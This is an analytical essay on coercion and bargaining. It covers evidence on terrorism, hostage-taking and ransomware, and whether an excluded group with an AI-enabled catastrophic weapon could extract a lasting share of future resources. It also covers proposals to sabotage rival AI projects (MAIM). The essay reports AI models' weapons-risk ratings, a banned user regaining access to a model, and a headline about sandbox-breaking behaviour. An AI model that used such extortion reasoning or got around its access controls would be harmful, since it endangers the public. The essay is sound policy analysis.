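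There was no such agreement by late November. On 15 November, Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a Russian state media report. Six days later, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that negotiations had stalled over the uranium stockpile. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, wants guarantees that Washington is serious before going further and says the uranium will not leave the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026).

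Araqchi's position makes sense given that Iran has already lost one deal. If Iran sends the uranium abroad, it can't get it back when the United States restores sanctions, as it did in 2018. If Iran dilutes the uranium at home, it can enrich it again, just as Washington can withdraw a waiver. In Spaniel's model, that ability to retaliate sustains a deal. But it also gives Israel and the United States, which have already attacked twice, a reason to attack again.

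## What armed groups without a state have won by threats

Armed groups without a state often collect money by threatening harm, but they seldom win lasting political change that way. Nearly all the nuclear evidence concerns states, which have cities, armies and borders that an enemy can attack in return. A small group may have none of these. It is weaker than a state but can be harder to punish, so its threats might not deter better than they compel.

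### Terrorism and political demands

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined whether 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 achieved their 42 declared policy goals. He counted a goal as a success if the group got at least part of what it wanted, and he credited terrorism with every success, whatever else might have caused it. Even so, the groups achieved only three goals, or 7%. Including four more that he calls limited successes raises the rate to 17%.

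Two groups account for all three successes. Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out in 2000. The Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka, controlled much of the island's northern and eastern coast from 1990. The Tigers' success was closer to brute force than to compellence, because they held the land themselves. The Sri Lankan army had taken all of it back by May 2009.

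Both groups wanted territory, and both attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. Sorting the 42 goals by these two features gives the following counts:

| Main target of the group's attacks | Territorial goals achieved | All goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, police or diplomats | 3 of 5 | 3 of 14 |
| Civilians | 0 of 3 | 0 of 28 |

Abrahms concludes that the choice of target matters more than the goal, because groups that mainly attack civilians fail even when their goals are limited. But only three of the goals in his list can be used to test this, and he counts one of them, al-Qaida's aim of expelling American forces from the Persian Gulf, as a limited success. Nine of the 28 groups mainly attacked military targets. Even if the choice of target made no difference, both successful groups would be among those nine about one time in ten.

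A larger study, Abrahms (2012), gives the claim about targets better support. It compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups and found that campaigns against civilians were significantly less effective than guerrilla campaigns against military targets. About 30% of the campaigns won at least partial compliance with at least one demand. That is a much easier test to meet than achieving each main goal, so the higher figure does not mean that these groups were more successful than those in the smaller study, where the rate was 7%.

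The 2006 sample also leaves out some likely winners, because it includes only groups still active after 2001, and a group that had already got what it wanted would have had little reason to keep fighting. The Irgun, which fought British rule in Palestine, and South Africa's African National Congress are missing. In a later book chapter, *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*, Abrahms argues that these groups succeeded by attacking military and other government targets. The distinction between government and civilian targets isn't always clear. In 1946 the Irgun bombed Jerusalem's King David Hotel, which housed the British administration, and killed 91 people, many of them civilians.

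### The dispute over suicide attacks

Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, found a much higher success rate. He compiled data on 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and argued that groups used them more and more because they had learned that the attacks worked. According to E-IR, an international relations website, he counted six of 11 campaigns as successful, and seven of 13 in his 2005 book.

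Pape asked whether the target had made a significant change in the direction the group wanted, while Abrahms asked whether the group had achieved its main goals. Pape counts Israel's 1994 withdrawal from parts of the Gaza Strip and the West Bank as two victories for Palestinian groups. Abrahms objects that the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% in the same period. The withdrawal was a real concession, but it fell far short of what the groups were fighting for.

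Eleven campaigns are too few to establish a success rate. Six successes out of 11 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. Ten of the campaigns targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey.

*Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism*, a 2008 reply to Pape, points out that his data contain only cases in which groups used suicide attacks. The reply concerns his explanation of why groups adopt the tactic, but the same gap affects his claim that it wins concessions. Without data on similar groups that did not use suicide attacks, we cannot tell whether the attacks won the concessions.

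### A place in negotiations

Unlike Pape, Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, compared groups that used terrorism with groups that did not. She followed 106 African rebel groups, 45 of which used terrorism, month by month from 1989 to 2010, and looked at whether attacks in one month made talks or concessions more likely in the next.

With other factors at their averages, a group that carried out no attacks had about a 30% chance of taking part in talks the following month. The chance nearly doubled after ten attacks and reached about 88% after 20. The average group carried out only 0.36 attacks a month, so 20 is an extreme case.

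Violence was also associated with larger concessions. Groups that carried out ten attacks received substantial concessions at nearly twice the rate of groups that carried out none. When Thomas counted only political concessions, excluding things such as food, supplies and security arrangements, the rate for groups with ten attacks was still about 56% higher.

She compares attacks with what happened a month later, so the concessions cannot have caused those attacks. But rebels who expect talks may attack more to get better terms, in which case the prospect of talks would be causing the violence. Her measure of terrorism also includes many attacks on government officials and property, so some of the successful terrorism she counts may be closer to a guerrilla campaign.

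Thomas thinks attacks help rebels by showing people that the government can't protect them, or by provoking reprisals that turn people against it. In the bargaining model, the attacks then raise both the rebels' chance of winning the war and the government's cost of fighting it. A weapon that could only destroy wouldn't raise the rebels' chance of winning.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compares how civil wars ended for 104 rebel groups that fought between 1989 and 2004. Fortna counted as terrorists the groups that systematically and indiscriminately attacked civilians. These groups were less likely than other rebels to win outright or reach a settlement, and their wars lasted longer. Her findings are consistent with Thomas's if terrorism makes governments willing to talk but makes a final agreement harder to reach. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research,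 similarly concludes that terrorism often succeeds as a way to communicate but largely fails to bring about substantive political change.

### Why targets may not believe a limited demand

Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology. In the 1960s and 1970s, Edward Jones argued that people infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. If a boy sees his mother close a door and the room becomes quieter, he assumes she wanted quiet. Similarly, when a group kills civilians and terrifies a country, people assume it wants to destroy their society, even if it says it only wants a province. They then see no point in conceding the province.

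His most detailed example is the change in Russian public opinion about Chechnya. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Russians mostly saw the Chechens as fighting for independence, and about 70% of Russians opposed the war. Russia signed an agreement in August 1996 that left Chechnya independent in practice. In September 1999, bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 people. Afterwards, only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and six months later 73% supported the army's advance into Chechnya.

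One of the polls suggests that the main problem was assurance. In it, 71% of Russians still liked the idea of trading land for peace but did not trust the Chechens to keep such a deal. The most common reason they gave was the terrorist attacks.

Russians had another reason to change their minds besides the bombings. In August 1999, Chechen commander Shamil Basayev had led an invasion of neighbouring Dagestan, which was good evidence that some Chechen fighters wanted more than Chechnya. It is uncertain who planted the bombs, but Abrahms is right that public opinion depended on whom Russians blamed.

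An earlier attack on civilians did win concessions. In June 1995, Basayev's men took more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, and over a hundred people died. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin negotiated with Basayev by telephone, agreed to a ceasefire and talks in Chechnya, and let the attackers go home. This is evidence that targets do not always infer extreme aims from extreme harm. Unlike the people killed in the apartment bombings, most of Basayev's hostages were still alive, so Russia could save them by complying.

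Hardliners may also gain influence after an attack. Abrahms argued in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, that terrorism lowers the odds of successful bargaining for this reason. Voters might no longer let a government compromise, even if it wanted to.

If the inference argument is right, more destructive threats can be less effective. A group that threatens mass killing to get something small increases what the target could lose by refusing. But the threat may also convince the target that more demands will follow, which raises the target's critical risk.

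### Hostages and ransoms

Abrahms leaves out campaigns that seek only money or the release of prisoners, so his 7% success rate covers policy demands only. Money and prisoner releases are the demands that small groups most often win.

Somali pirates collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms from 2005 to 2012, according to *Pirate Trails* (2013), a report by the World Bank, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and Interpol. The New York Times reported in 2014 that al-Qaida and its direct affiliates had earned at least $125 million from kidnapping since 2008. Most of that money came from European governments, which denied paying.

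Paying ransoms seems to save hostages' lives. New America, an American think tank, found in 2017 that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups had gone free, compared with 25% of American hostages. The United States refused to pay ransoms, while several European governments were willing to. Other factors, such as which group held the hostages, may account for some of the gap, but it is hard to explain without the ransoms.

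Taking hostages sometimes wins political concessions too. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), cite a Filipino lorry driver held hostage in Iraq, who was released in July 2004 after the Philippines withdrew its troops. Only about 50 Filipino soldiers were there, and they were due to leave the following month, so the government gave up very little. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas had held for five years, but it did not give Hamas any land or a say in how Israel was run.

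### Ransomware

Criminals use software called ransomware to lock an organisation's files, then sell the victim the key. In 2025, FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that tracks financial crime, analysed reports from American financial institutions. It found about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023, in 1,512 incidents, and about $734 million for 2024, in 1,476. The median payment in 2024 was about $155,000. The true totals are probably higher, because some payments go unreported.

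Ransomware gangs avoid the main weakness of a nuclear threat, which is that the target may think it is a bluff. They have already locked the victim's files and lose almost nothing by leaving them locked, so the victim has no reason to think they are bluffing. Schelling described this form of compellence, in which the harm continues until the victim complies. The victim usually can't retaliate, since many gangs operate from countries that will not arrest them.

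A ransomware victim will pay more if it thinks the decryption key is likely to work. Suppose rebuilding its systems would cost a company $10 million, and a working key would save it $8 million of that. The company should be willing to pay up to $6 million if it thinks the key has a 75% chance of working, but no more than $2 million if it thinks the chance is 25%. A gang with many victims can therefore make more money by supplying working keys, even though it may never deal with the same victim again.

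Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, which is a less reliable source of income because a victim can test a decryption key but cannot check that a gang has deleted every copy of a file. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had already paid. That year the American company UnitedHealth paid $22 million after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, and a second gang then threatened to publish the same data.

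Victims seem less willing to pay when attackers have stolen their data without locking it. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, reported that 23% of the victims it dealt with in the third quarter of 2025 paid, compared with 19% of those whose data was stolen but not locked. Coveware sells its services to victims, and its cases are not a random sample, but the gap is in the direction we would expect.

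Demands also have to be small compared with the loss. In 2021, an attack by the gang DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million because every day of closure was expensive for it and its customers. The damage attracted the FBI, which recovered more than half of the money within weeks. By then, DarkSide had announced that it was closing.

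Conti, a gang that made political threats, did worse. In April 2022, it attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. When the government refused, Conti doubled its demand and called on Costa Ricans to overthrow it. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency and did not pay. Conti probably had nothing credible to offer in return for a change of government, since nobody could have trusted it not to attack the next one.

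A group that wants a share of political power would have trouble copying the ransom business. It would usually be dealing with one government instead of hundreds of companies, so it could not build a record of keeping its word. A share of power would also be worth far more to the government than a ransom. And if the threatened harm could not be undone, the target would gain nothing by giving in after the group had carried out its threat.

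### Protection for groups that hold territory

Hezbollah's record shows the difference between using threats for protection and using them to extract concessions. After their war in 2006, Hezbollah and Israel avoided another full-scale war for 17 years, while Hezbollah built up a stock of rockets that could reach most of Israel. Both sides had reason to fear what the other could do. In October 2023, Hezbollah began firing across the border and said it would continue until Israel stopped its war in Gaza. Israel refused this compellent demand. In September 2024, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of its commanders. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November, even though the war in Gaza continued.

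The long peace before 2023 is consistent with successful deterrence, but as with states, we can't be sure that Israel would otherwise have attacked. Hezbollah also had an army that could inflict heavy losses on an invading force, so its rockets were not its only protection. The same is true of the United Wa State Army, which controls part of eastern Myanmar. It has tens of thousands of fighters and close ties to China, and the Myanmar army has mostly left it alone since a ceasefire in 1989.

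Holding territory doesn't guarantee an armed group's safety. The Tamil Tigers governed towns, had a small navy and carried out suicide bombings in the capital, and the government still destroyed them. The Taliban lost control of Afghanistan within months of the September 2001 attacks because they would not hand over Osama bin Laden. A group with territory can reach an agreement more easily because it has something to protect and can enforce a ceasefire among its own people, but its enemy also knows where to send the army.

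Criminal groups have occasionally used violence to stop a state from arresting them. In October 2019, Mexican soldiers captured Ovidio Guzmán, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, in the city of Culiacán. Hundreds of gunmen attacked across the city and took soldiers hostage, and the government released Guzmán within hours. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said he ordered the release to save lives. In January 2023, soldiers captured Guzmán again and flew him out of the city before the cartel could get him back. Mexico sent him to the United States later that year.

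Pablo Escobar won a larger concession in Colombia. His Medellín cartel bombed public places, killed judges and kidnapped journalists to stop the government from sending traffickers to the United States for trial. In June 1991, Colombia's constitutional assembly voted to ban the extradition of Colombians, and Escobar surrendered the same day to a prison built to his own specifications. Bribery probably helped, but he won the ban largely through attacks on civilians and officials, so it counts against any claim that such attacks never work. Escobar wanted to avoid punishment and keep what he had, though, which is closer to protection than to extraction. His gains also didn't last. He escaped in 1992, police killed him in 1993, and Colombia allowed extradition again in 1997.

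Groups that rely only on hiding seem to get little protection from their ability to do harm. Governments pursue al-Qaida and similar organisations because they are dangerous, and the members who survive mostly do so by not being found. Hiding makes a group hard to retaliate against, which helps it carry out attacks or collect ransoms. But a group that has to stay hidden can't openly govern land or hold office, so it would struggle to keep a share of anything it won.

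### Weapons of mass destruction

No non-state group is known to have won a political concession by using or threatening to use a weapon of mass destruction. However, very few groups have had such a weapon, and in the best-known case the group made no demand.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. Abrahms lists the group's goal as creating a utopian society in Japan and records no success. Aum did not offer to stop in return for anything, so the case does not test compellence. Its leaders appear to have hoped the attack would disrupt an expected police raid. Police raided the group's buildings two days after the attack, and Japan executed Aum's leader in 2018.

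Basayev came closer to making a nuclear-related threat. In November 1995, he told a Russian television crew where to find a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and warned that he could attack the city with such material. Russia is not known to have conceded anything in response, whereas he had won a ceasefire five months earlier by taking hostages at gunpoint.

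## Could an excluded group with AI-enabled weapons demand a share of the future?

A group left out when others divide power and resources could probably use a catastrophic AI-enabled weapon to make the others more reluctant to suppress the group. Using the weapon to win a lasting share of future resources or political control would be much harder. No excluded group is known to have such a weapon, so both conclusions are inferred from what states and armed groups have achieved with other weapons.

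### What developers have found so far

AI developers rate their models' dangers against thresholds they set themselves. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October, one level below Critical for biological and chemical risks.

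Anthropic (2026) assumes that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company describes this assumption as conservative, so the ability is not proven. It concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach its threshold for novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

Later models have not clearly changed the situation for biology. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again judged its model below the novel-weapons threshold. In the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would cross the threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of a model OpenAI released the same month, found mixed changes in biological capability and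 no clear jump.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the best-known test with people, gave a less alarming result than the ratings might suggest. Language models did not significantly improve the laboratory work of 153 novices. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to the models and 6.6% of those with only the internet. But the models dated from mid-2025, and a pooled estimate for a typical task is consistent with anything from a 26% fall in success to a 2.6-fold rise. On a written virology test, novices with AI help scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So a good written score may be a poor guide to what a person can do in a laboratory.

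None of these findings concerns a group that has a working weapon and wants a share of the future. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack. But University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) found that Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, had used several chatbots, partly for help with explosives.

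The people whose biology work has most worried Anthropic seem to be insiders. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. Anthropic described the people in the five cases it detailed as working scientists and could not tell whether they intended harm. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* adds that one case had links to a military research institute and another to a state-associated laboratory.

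### How such a weapon would differ from a nuclear arsenal

An AI-enabled weapon held by a small group would probably be easier to hide than a nuclear arsenal, but worse for bargaining in most other ways. The right-hand column below is inference, since there are no real cases to examine.

| | A state's nuclear arsenal | A small group's AI-enabled weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Proving it exists | A test uses up one bomb and leaves the rest | Proof may show the target what to fix or prepare for |
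| Surviving a first strike | Submarines are hard to find | Copies of software are easy to hide, but people and equipment are not |
| Harm to the user | Retaliation, sanctions and isolation | A manhunt, and perhaps harm to the group's own supporters |
| Defences | No reliable defence against a large arsenal | Defences may catch up within years |
| Verifying disarmament | Inspectors can count warheads and bomb material | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

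A cyberweapon loses value when its owner demonstrates it, because a target that sees the attack can repair the flaw and look for others like it. CNA reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes. The Chevalier d'Eon, by contrast, could publish some diplomatic papers without making the secret ones he kept back any less dangerous. This weakness of cyberweapons fits the title of Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's 2019 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, "Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation".

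Proof of a biological weapon would have a similar drawback, because it would help a government prepare for an outbreak and search for the people responsible. But if a group offers no proof, officials have little reason to take it more seriously than a hoaxer.

The group's ability to survive a first strike depends on whether it has its own AI model or relies on a company's. A company can close the group's account. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the widely available version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research tasks, and that organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Closing accounts does not always work, however. Business Standard reports that one operator Anthropic had banned later regained access. A group with its own copy of a capable model would be safer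 from being cut off, but police could still arrest its members and seize their equipment.

Using the weapon could also hurt the group's own side. Nobody can keep a contagious disease away from the people the group claims to represent, and an attack on a country's power supply would hit its supporters along with everyone else. Nor could the group rely on anonymity to escape punishment, because it would have to say who it is to receive a share of the future. Anonymity might protect an attacker who only wanted to cause harm. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, as summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, warns that investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack.

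Defences may improve quickly because defenders can use AI too. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But he said the newest model had roughly doubled the previous one's results at finding flaws, so it is too early to say defenders are winning. Biological defences may take longer, because people have to manufacture vaccines and equipment as well as design them.

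The group would also find it hard to trade away its weapon the way Ukraine traded away its Soviet warheads. Officials could count those warheads and watch them leave. A group that handed over a computer might have kept a copy of everything on it, and its members would still know what they had learned. The target would therefore have less reason to offer anything in return for disarmament. But the group would also be less exposed than Ukraine if the other side broke its word, because it might be able to restore what it had given up.

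### "Do not suppress us"

A demand to be left alone meets most of the conditions under which deterrence has worked for states. The stronger side can comply by doing nothing. The excluded group also has more at stake. In the earlier critical-risk example, the group would accept a 92% risk of disaster to avoid suppression, while the stronger party would accept only a 5% risk to suppress it.

Those figures assume that the weapon survives the attack, which a small group can't take for granted. Suppose the group would certainly cause a disaster if any part of its weapon survived. A stronger party willing to accept a 5% risk of disaster should attack if it has a better than 95% chance of destroying the whole weapon in one strike. It may also have more to gain from attacking than the example assumed, since destroying the weapon would end the danger. If it valued this enough to accept a 34% risk,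 it would attack even if its chance of success were only about two in three.

An excluded group's weapon gives the stronger side a reason to hold back, but also a reason to attack that it might not otherwise have had. Governments pursue al-Qaida because it is dangerous, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites before Iran had a bomb. A group that nobody had planned to suppress could end up less safe after arming itself. It would be in most danger while it was still building the weapon, or just after others learned of it.

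Hezbollah and the United Wa State Army also had fighters and territory they could use to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. A small group with only an AI-enabled weapon would depend on a single threat, and carrying it out would bring disaster on the group itself.

The group would also have to decide what counts as suppression. A government could arrest one member, cut off the group's bank accounts, then restrict its access to computers. None of these steps alone would justify causing a catastrophe. NATO countries got around Russia's threats in a similar way by sending Ukraine one new kind of weapon at a time. A threat meant to protect the group would therefore work better against an open attack on all its members than against slow pressure.

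Even if deterrence succeeded completely, the group would only keep what it already had. If it holds 10 of the economy's 100 units and the economy grows to 1,100 while its holdings stay the same, its share falls from 10% to less than 1%. It would be no poorer than before, but it might have no influence. To avoid this, the group would have to demand more than its safety.

### "Give us a lasting share"

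A share of the future is a much bigger demand than those that threats have won in the past. The nuclear threats that plausibly worked since 1945 were meant to achieve things like getting newly placed missiles removed or starting talks. Small armed groups have mostly won money or the release of prisoners. A permanent say in how others govern themselves is worth far more than a ransom, and if a group threatens mass death to get it, its targets may conclude, as Abrahms describes, that the group wants to destroy their society.

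A lasting share also faces Fearon's commitment problem, because the stronger side would have to keep paying after the weapon stopped working. Suppose it agrees to pay the group 10 units a year, which would total 1,000 over a century, but new defences make the weapon useless after five years. The group has received only 50 units by then, and the stronger side has nothing to fear from stopping.

Advanced AI could make the problem worse by further strengthening the stronger side. When Iran negotiated in 2015, it had some reason to expect that it would still be a country with an army and a nuclear industry ten years later. An excluded group might expect the other side to have far more wealth, better surveillance and much better defences in ten years, and its own position to have hardly changed. It therefore has a reason to demand a great deal at once, or to use its threat before the weapon is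 obsolete, while the stronger side has a reason to make promises and wait.

If the stronger side made a single irreversible transfer, such as land or a large stock of computing equipment, the group would not have to rely on those promises. It would keep its share even after the weapon stopped working. The transfer is irreversible only if the group can defend what it receives, or if others will. Egypt, which has an army, has kept the Sinai Peninsula since Israel returned it. But if a small group receives a valuable data centre inside the country it threatened, the government can send police to take the building back.

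The transfer would also do nothing to stop another demand, which Schwarz and Sonin see as the weakness of any single large payment. Here it might even help fund the next threat. The more securely the group held what it had received, the less the stronger side could do to punish it for asking again.

Continuing payments reverse the difficulty. The stronger side has better assurance against new demands because it can respond to them by stopping payment, but the group can rely on being paid only while it can restart the threat. This arrangement can work if both sides expect to be able to hurt each other for a long time, as in Spaniel's model of payments for unbuilt weapons. It works badly for an AI-enabled weapon that will soon be obsolete. A mixture that includes payments to help the group become secure without the weapon might do better, but the stronger side would be paying to create a rival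 it could no longer control.

Some researchers think advanced AI could make promises more durable. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill (2025) suggests that AI could help institutions preserve their aims for a very long time. He also suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so their first owners might keep them indefinitely. If he is right, an agreement could in principle outlast the threat that produced it.

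The further inference that this would help an excluded group is doubtful. The group would have to trust an enforcement system that the stronger side had probably built. The weapon would also have to remain a threat until that system existed. If defences improved first, the group would lose its leverage before anyone could make it a binding promise.

### When nobody owns the future yet

The best reason to doubt that the evidence on compellence applies here is that nobody yet owns most of what advanced AI may produce. The argument so far has treated a share as something the group would have to take from others. When Russia demands the rest of Donetsk, it is demanding land where Ukrainians already live. An excluded group could say that it is asking nobody to give anything up. It would threaten to act only if others divided the future without it, so they could comply by not doing that.

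Loss aversion might also strengthen the excluded group's resolve instead of the target's. In the mug experiments, people demanded a high price for what they already had. If the stronger side has not yet received the new wealth, giving some of it away may feel to its leaders like a smaller gain rather than a loss. The group will feel exclusion as a loss if it thinks it is due an equal share. No experiment has tested this with threats over resources that do not exist yet, and the effect would depend on what each side expects.

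Whether the demand is deterrent depends on how the group would be excluded. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from claiming territory in space. If several governments agreed to divide space among themselves, they would be making a visible change, and a threat to stop them would be deterrent. Income from AI, however, goes to whoever owns the models and data centres unless a government taxes or redistributes it. A group can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it. Including it would require new laws and payments, so the same demand, "do not shut us out", would be compellent.

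The status quo may also shift while people argue about it, because each new data centre gives its owners something they will later regard as theirs. A threat that looked like deterrence before the division could become compellence within a few years, just as the American aim over Cuba changed from keeping missiles out to removing them.

Permanent exclusion could also raise the stakes to something close to survival. Unlike a group that loses an election, a group left out of a settlement lasting thousands of years may never get another chance. If its members can no longer earn a living and have no vote, they may fear that their safety depends entirely on the goodwill of people who don't need them. In the earlier example, a desperate challenger would accept a 50% risk of disaster to gain 20 units. We can't rule out such behavior based on the historical record, because it contains almost no challengers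 in that position.

But exclusion from power need not leave people poor or unsafe. If the economy grows enormously, a modest guaranteed income might make them richer than they are today. The stronger side could make the group less desperate by offering this income to everyone, without giving the group any political control. It could also offer jobs, money or citizenship to individual members. A small group may fall apart if a few members accept, whereas a state's citizens can seldom change sides during a crisis.

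Granting the group a small share of vast resources might also take very little from everyone else. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) argue that people with different values could gain a great deal by trading. For example, if one group cared mainly about preserving life on Earth and another wanted to build settlements around distant stars, each could get most of what it wanted.

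The formula for critical risk shows why the amount of future resources matters. The table below uses invented numbers. The group again holds 10 units and demands 20 more, and it would accept a 15% risk of disaster to get them. The stronger party starts with 90 units and expects to receive all the new ones. A disaster would destroy the new resources and leave the stronger party at −100.

| New resources | Demands the stronger party expects | What yielding would cost it | Highest risk it would accept to avoid yielding |
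|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 20 | 11% |
| 100 units | One | 20 | 7% |
| 1,000 units | One | 20 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 units | Ten | 200 | 17% |

With 1,000 new units at stake, the stronger party should give in to a single demand even when the risk of refusing is much lower than the risk the group would accept. Risking such a future to save less than 2% of it would be foolish. This is a serious argument for generosity, whether or not the group is right or deserving.

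The group's leverage depends on its weapon being able to destroy the future as well as harm the present. If a disaster would destroy 50 units of the stronger party's resources and leave the rest intact, that party would accept up to a 40% risk of it before giving up 20 units. Even an attack that killed many thousands of people might not stop the economic transformation. The biggest threats may therefore come from a weapon far more destructive than any the published ratings describe, or from one aimed at the AI projects.

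### Threatening to sabotage the winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a threat against AI projects from rival states, not small groups. They expect that if one state came close to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept that state's dominance. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

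MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. A state threatens to make its rival's bid for dominance fail by sabotaging it, and the rival can comply by not making the bid. Sabotage would harm the state that carried it out much less than a nuclear war would, so the threat should be easier to believe. If the rival has already begun its bid, the threat becomes one of compellence, because the rival has to stop.

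Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold (2025) in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubt that states would know enough about one another's work. A state could miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed that one had happened. David Abecassis (2025) argues in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal needs clearer red lines that leave enough time to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) are also skeptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

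Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable partly because a state whose submarines can retaliate after an attack has no need to hurry. The critics are right that MAIM lacks this advantage. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so uncertainty about the rival's progress gives it a reason to attack early. But nuclear-armed states have often lived with vague red lines, as Russia and NATO have over Ukraine, and they might learn to do so under MAIM.

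The case for extending MAIM from states to an excluded group is weak. The group might have to stop every leading project, because any that survived could still shut it out. If there were six projects and it had an independent 80% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all six would be only 26%. Its attacks would also turn several powerful states against it at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not propose giving small groups this kind of veto, and their strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors.

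### Why the stronger side might refuse a cheap demand

A government might refuse a demand it could easily meet because yielding would show others that threats work. In the last row of the table, the government expects ten groups to make the same demand. Yielding to all of them would mean giving up 200 units, so it would accept a 17% risk of disaster rather than yield, slightly more than the group would accept. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, which limits how many can make nuclear threats. If AI makes catastrophic weapons much easier to build, far more groups could make such demands, and each successful threat would encourage others to try.

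Many of the claims would probably be false. Suppose a government hears from 50 groups and thinks that one of them has a real weapon. Giving each group 20 units would use up all 1,000 units that the transformation added. The government could refuse them all, but that would mean refusing the dangerous one too. It would do best to find out which group was telling the truth, and what it learned would also help it plan an attack on that group.

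Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats endanger the kind of compromise they hope for. If groups can gain by threatening outcomes that others consider terrible, some may put their effort into threats instead of offering something useful in trade. Much could be lost even if everyone gave in, and more if somebody carried out a threat. People who want a generous settlement may therefore have good reason to refuse to bargain under threat.

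Spending money on defence has an advantage over paying a claimant, because defence helps against every claimant. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security Newswire lists as a measure to deter bioterrorism. It is too early to know how well either will work.

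Defences also make it more attractive to refuse and wait. Suppose refusing the group carries a 3% risk of disaster in the first year, and better defences halve the risk every year after that, for a total of about 6%. A government facing a single small demand with 1,000 new units at stake should still concede, since it should accept at most a 1.7% risk to avoid conceding, but it should refuse if it expects ten such demands. However, a group that can see the defences coming may act in the first year, so preparing them could raise the first-year risk above 3%.

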